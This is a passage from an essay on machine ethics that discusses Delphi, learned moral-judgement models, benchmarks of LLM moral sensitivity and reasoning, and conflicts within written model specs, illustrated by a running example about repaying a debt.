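Learning from examples seems to avoid the completeness requirement, because nobody has to list the exceptions to "pay your debts" or decide beforehand which facts matter. The designers collect cases that people have already judged and train a program until its verdicts match those judgments. Prior thought people also learn moral rules from cases.

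### Delphi

The best-known attempt is Delphi, which its developers first described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). A user types a short description of an act, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi returns a verdict, in this case "it's bad". *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. The developers trained a language model, a program that predicts text, on 1.7 million moral judgements, most of them from educated white Americans doing paid tasks online.

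Jiang and colleagues used examples instead of rules for two reasons. Programs handle abstract rules badly when the rules conflict, as "don't lie" and "don't hurt the people you love" do when someone tells a kind lie. Researchers also have to rely more on their own moral views when they write rules than when they collect other people's verdicts.

Delphi matched the human verdicts on 92.8% of examples it hadn't seen before, while general-purpose language models matched between 60.2% and 79.5%. It also responded sensibly to added details. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. In a test with 259 situations, added context always moved Delphi's verdicts in the same direction as people's. Agreement fell to 74.5% when the size of the change counted as well.

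Delphi therefore behaves like a defeasible reasoner, although nobody wrote a default rule about bears for it. It is also close to being a formal system, because it consists of about eleven billion numbers and exact instructions for combining them with the user's words. A machine could check every step of the calculation without exercising judgement, but none of the numbers is a moral premise.

Delphi still judges only the description it receives. If someone types "killing a bear" without saying whether a child is in danger, Delphi answers anyway. The people who supplied its examples presumably judged an ordinary case, assuming that nothing unusual was going on. That assumption plays the same role as Holton's "That's it", but nobody wrote it down, so nobody can check whether it holds in a new case. If Carl typed "not paying a debt on the day it falls due", he would leave out Dora's plan, and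 training could not supply the missing fact.

### Relevance from the training data

A learned system also learns which facts are relevant from its examples. Suppose 10,000 of them concern debts, and only ten of those mention a creditor who will use the money to hurt someone. A system that ignored creditors' plans could still match people's verdicts in 99.9% of these cases. A high score on typical cases is therefore weak evidence that a system will recognise a rare defeater.

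*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critical response to Delphi, argues that it is unclear what would make a sample of situations representative of those that call for moral judgement. Pollsters can sample from an electoral roll, but there is no comparable list of moral situations. The paper also objects that Delphi's data mix moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk if one is allergic to soy is "it's bad", which sounds more like medical advice. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included social conventions, because some psychologists see no coherent distinction between these and morality. That may justify including table manners, but it doesn't explain the judgement about soy milk.

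The public soon found other odd verdicts. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also got it to produce racist and sexist statements, and within days the website carried a disclaimer.

Jiang and colleagues later measured such prejudice by combining 213 descriptions of people with 38 human rights to make 8,094 sentences, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often those about people of low social or economic status. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", it rejected only 0.2%, so it may have treated the original sentences partly as reports of how the world is. If a rule-based system had the same prejudice, one of its rules would need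 an exception such as "unless they are poor", and anyone reading the rules could object.

### Asking for the missing fact

If a friend asks whether it is wrong to lie to someone, most of us would want to know what the lie is about. *ClarifyDelphi* (2022) describes a model trained to generate such questions. The model starts with a situation and a default verdict ("bad", "ok" or "good") and searches for the question whose answers would most strengthen or weaken that verdict.

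For Carl, "What will she do with the money?" is a better question than "Where did you meet her?" because some answers to the first would reverse the verdict. A system that asks good questions doesn't need a complete description, since it can start with the facts most likely to change its verdict. But it still has to know which answers would matter, so it faces the relevance problem when choosing what to ask.

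General-purpose language models rarely ask clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognise an ambiguous question and still answer it without asking what the user means. Anthropic's Claude models asked more often than the others, but still rarely. The experiment used general questions, not moral ones. If models respond to moral questions in the same way, a user who leaves out the decisive fact will usually get a verdict anyway.

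### Finding what matters

Most tests of moral judgement give the machine a tidy story. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that the story's writer has already done much of the work by keeping the facts that clearly matter, leaving out details like the weather and the furniture, using words like "steal" and "lie", and ending with a question about what to do. Readers also expect a storyteller to mention only what is relevant.

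The researchers asked six language models and a group of lay people to respond to 12 published stories of this kind by listing the morally relevant features, weighing them, explaining why they mattered, reaching a verdict and saying what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the lay people at any of the five tasks, and four did better at finding the relevant features.

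A second experiment used 12 new stories with less loaded language and the relevant facts mixed among irrelevant ones, and 586 judges compared the answers. Three of the six models did significantly worse than lay people at finding the relevant facts, and professional philosophers did no better than lay people. The models' disadvantage was modest. The study's estimates imply that judges would prefer the weakest model's list to the lay person's about 41% of the time. The comparison also favoured the humans, because the researchers selected the best of several human answers to each story but used each model's first answer.

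Four models in the first experiment and one in the second were better than people at identifying what further information would help. So models may be able to identify missing facts when told to, even if they seldom request them unprompted.

These were models from 2024 and early 2025. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues tested eight newer models on 1,000 cases in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), with more optimistic results. They added irrelevant details, short emotional stories or unrelated conversations, and checked whether each model still named the same relevant features. A program scored how similar the lists were in meaning. Average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, whereas lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not their general content.

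But a high average can hide one important omission. Suppose a model lists eight features of Carl's situation, then omits only Dora's plan when noise is added. If the seven surviving features score 0.9 each and the missing one scores 0.6 against its nearest match, the average is still 0.86. The model would look as stable as the best in the study, even though it had omitted the one fact that reverses the verdict. The researchers warn that a model could also score perfectly by giving the same generic answer every time.

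### Adding a detail

Verdicts can change even when the added detail is irrelevant. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant but had no bearing on the moral question. An unpleasant story might describe a foul smell. They placed the stories before moral choices, such as whether to help or ignore a hit-and-run victim.

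In the small model Llama-3.2-3B, unpleasant stories reduced the probability of choosing the act that follows the moral rule by over 30% on average, even in clear-cut cases. The effects on the much more capable GPT-4.1 were mostly not statistically significant. Irrelevant details may also affect people, since some experiments suggest that people are more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Carl's default rules avoid this problem. If we add "there is a foul smell" to his facts, he still draws the same conclusion about the debt, because no rule mentions smells.

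The closest experimental test of the completeness requirement adds details that plausibly *are* relevant. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, the only way to save some hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. The researchers changed the dilemmas in up to three ways: spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, and replacing strangers with people close to the person choosing, so that the hostages became "your family".

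Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that had followed the rules strictly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of a similar size. People shifted most when the victims were close to them (12.2 points), less when the suffering was vivid (10.5), and least when the benefits were explicit (8.3), whereas most models responded most strongly to the benefits.

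These results support the worry behind the completeness requirement, because a description that omits who the hostages are may lead to a different verdict from one that includes it. But we can't tell from them how often this happens, since an average shift of ten points could come from a small change in every dilemma or a complete reversal in one out of ten.

Only the change from strangers to family clearly adds a new fact. Anyone who knows that killing the leader will save the hostages already knows that it will prevent deaths, and can guess that the hostages are frightened. If mentioning these things changes a model's verdict, the model may be giving two verdicts on one situation. In that case, even a complete description wouldn't determine the verdict, because its author would still have to decide what to emphasize. In a derivation, by contrast, repeating a premise doesn't change the result.

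Sauter and Schirmer also found a way to make a model more or less sensitive to context by adjusting its internal activity as it runs. They suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more. Whoever sets the level has to decide how much family ties or suffering should count, which is the sort of decision that learning from examples was supposed to spare designers.

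### Judging the reasoning

A system might reach a good verdict for bad reasons, so some researchers grade the reasons instead. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. For these, 53 experts in moral philosophy listed 23,018 points that a good answer should include or avoid, at least 20 for each dilemma, and weighted them from −3 to +3. A language model then checks which points another model's reasoning contains.

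To check whether the criteria favoured one side, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments received average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test therefore seems to measure how well someone argues, whichever side they take, so a high score is not evidence that the conclusion is right.

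The models were good at avoiding harmful advice, meeting between 72% and 85.5% of the criteria for it. They did worse at explaining how competing considerations affect one another, scoring between 27% and 65%. Their scores barely correlated with their results on mathematics or programming tests. They also missed relevant facts. In a dilemma about using AI in mental health care, one model didn't consider the patients.

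Even here, experts had to list what was relevant to each dilemma, a task the designers of Delphi had hoped to avoid. The experts used these lists to mark the answers, not to produce them.

A model's stated reasons may also fail to support its verdict. *CLASH* (2025) presented models with high-stakes dilemmas from different characters' points of view and asked whether each character would find an act acceptable. In one dilemma, two models reasoned correctly that waiting in the emergency room went against the character's core value, but both answered "ambiguous" when the answer should have been "no". Such mistakes, which can't occur in a formal derivation, were more common in smaller models.

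### Written principles

Developers of language models don't rely on examples alone. They also write a document describing how their models should behave, and use it in training. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes such documents as a mixture of high-level principles and specific rules.

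One might want both specific rules and general principles. A specific rule is easy to apply but, like the simple rule about debts, goes wrong wherever its author forgot an exception. A principle such as "assume best intentions", from OpenAI's document, allows for exceptions that nobody listed, but the reader has to find them.

Zhang and colleagues tested how often written principles leave the answer open. They used language models to write requests in which two values conflict, such as doing what the user asks and serving the interests of a business. In one, a manager with half an hour before a board meeting wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. The researchers gave over 300,000 of these requests to 12 models from four companies. On more than 220,000 of them, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly. On more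 than 70,000, most of the models diverged substantially.

These counts, about 73% and 23% of the total, don't tell us how often the principles run out in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to cause trouble. Different companies also train their models on different documents, so a disagreement between two companies' models needn't mean that either document is unclear. Results for five OpenAI models, which share one document, are better evidence. Three language models, one of which was also among the five being tested, read that document and voted on whether each answer complied with it:

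| | Random requests | Requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| All five answers comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one answer is doubtful or doesn't comply | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five are doubtful or don't comply | 1.1% | 5.1% |

In the last row, five quite different answers all fail, so the fault may lie with the document. Zhang and colleagues examined some of these cases and found principles that contradict each other. If someone asks for information that is risky but has a legitimate use in research, answering can violate the safety rules, and refusing can violate "assume best intentions". In standard deontic logic, a pair of conflicting rules lets us derive anything. A language model just gives one answer or another, so the contradiction can go unnoticed until somebody compares several models.

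The three judges also often disagreed, though they read the same document and the same answers. Each pair agreed between 67.5% and 76.8% of the time. Agreement among all three was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. One judge accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, but another rejected it as inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. The document required factual accuracy but apparently didn't make clear whether an omission can violate that requirement.

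Adding more rules would settle some of these cases. But somebody would have to interpret the words in each new rule, just as Carl had to decide whether a lawsuit counts as hurting Dora's former husband.

### Verdicts without premises

When Carl's friend turned out to have overheard a play rehearsal, Carl could see which of his conclusions depended on the phone call and withdraw just those. If Delphi outputs that he ought not to pay, he can't see which premises that verdict depends on. If the verdict is wrong, he can't tell whether the mistake is about the situation or about what people owe each other, the two kinds of mistake that Prior distinguished. Someone harmed by the verdict can't point to a false premise and ask for it to be corrected.

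Correcting the system is also harder than correcting a set of explicit rules, where developers can delete a rule and know that it is gone. To reduce Delphi's prejudices, Jiang and colleagues took 78,131 queries from the public website, had people correct the answers, and trained a new version on the results. The new version rejected 0.7% of the sentences about human rights, down from 1.3%.

Looking inside the model may eventually help. Researchers can sometimes change a model's moral verdicts by altering one of its components, but they then have to work out what that component responds to. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) sets out a way to test this in 14 models. A component that affects the verdict on a theft would be much like a moral premise only if it responded to moral content, rather than to any breach of a norm, including bad manners, or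 just to a word such as "morally" in the question.

Prior noted that people can't always explain their verdicts either. But we can at least ask someone to think again about a particular fact, and she can tell us whether she had considered it.

### Joining the two methods

Since learned systems can read ordinary descriptions and explicit rules are easy to inspect, several researchers have tried to combine them. Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid version of Delphi that works in four steps:

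1. It rephrases the user's description and breaks it into parts. "Shooting a bear to save your child" contains "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each version and each part, and adds verdicts from ten explicit rules, such as "do not kill", which the philosopher Bernard Gert proposed.
3. It marks the pairs of verdicts that conflict.
4. It searches for the overall verdict that fits best with the others.

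The original Delphi gave a neutral verdict on mass genocide for the greater good. The hybrid also used paraphrases of the query, the phrase "mass genocide" by itself and the rule against killing. Nearly all of these produced a negative verdict, so the hybrid's final answer was negative. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on extreme queries from the public website, but 2% less accurate on ordinary examples.

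The hybrid can show which verdicts it combined and which it discarded, so a designer can trace some mistakes and change a rule. But many of the verdicts it combines come from Delphi, and nobody can trace those any further. If Delphi's verdicts on several versions of a sentence share a bias, comparing them won't reveal it. And the rule against killing applies only if the system detects that the description involves a killing.

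A designer could instead use the learned part only to extract facts and leave every verdict to the rules. In Carl's case, a language model would extract from his messages that the debt falls due today and that a friend says Dora means to hurt someone. His three default rules would then produce the verdict. If the verdict were wrong, we could find out whether the mistake was in the extraction or in the rules.

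But Carl's rules don't mention his children. If he had told the model that paying would leave them hungry, it could have reported this accurately, but no rule would have used it. The designer could let the model add a warning whenever something in the messages seems to matter and no rule covers it. We might not be able to tell why the model had flagged the children's hunger, but Carl could decide for himself whether it was a reason not to pay.
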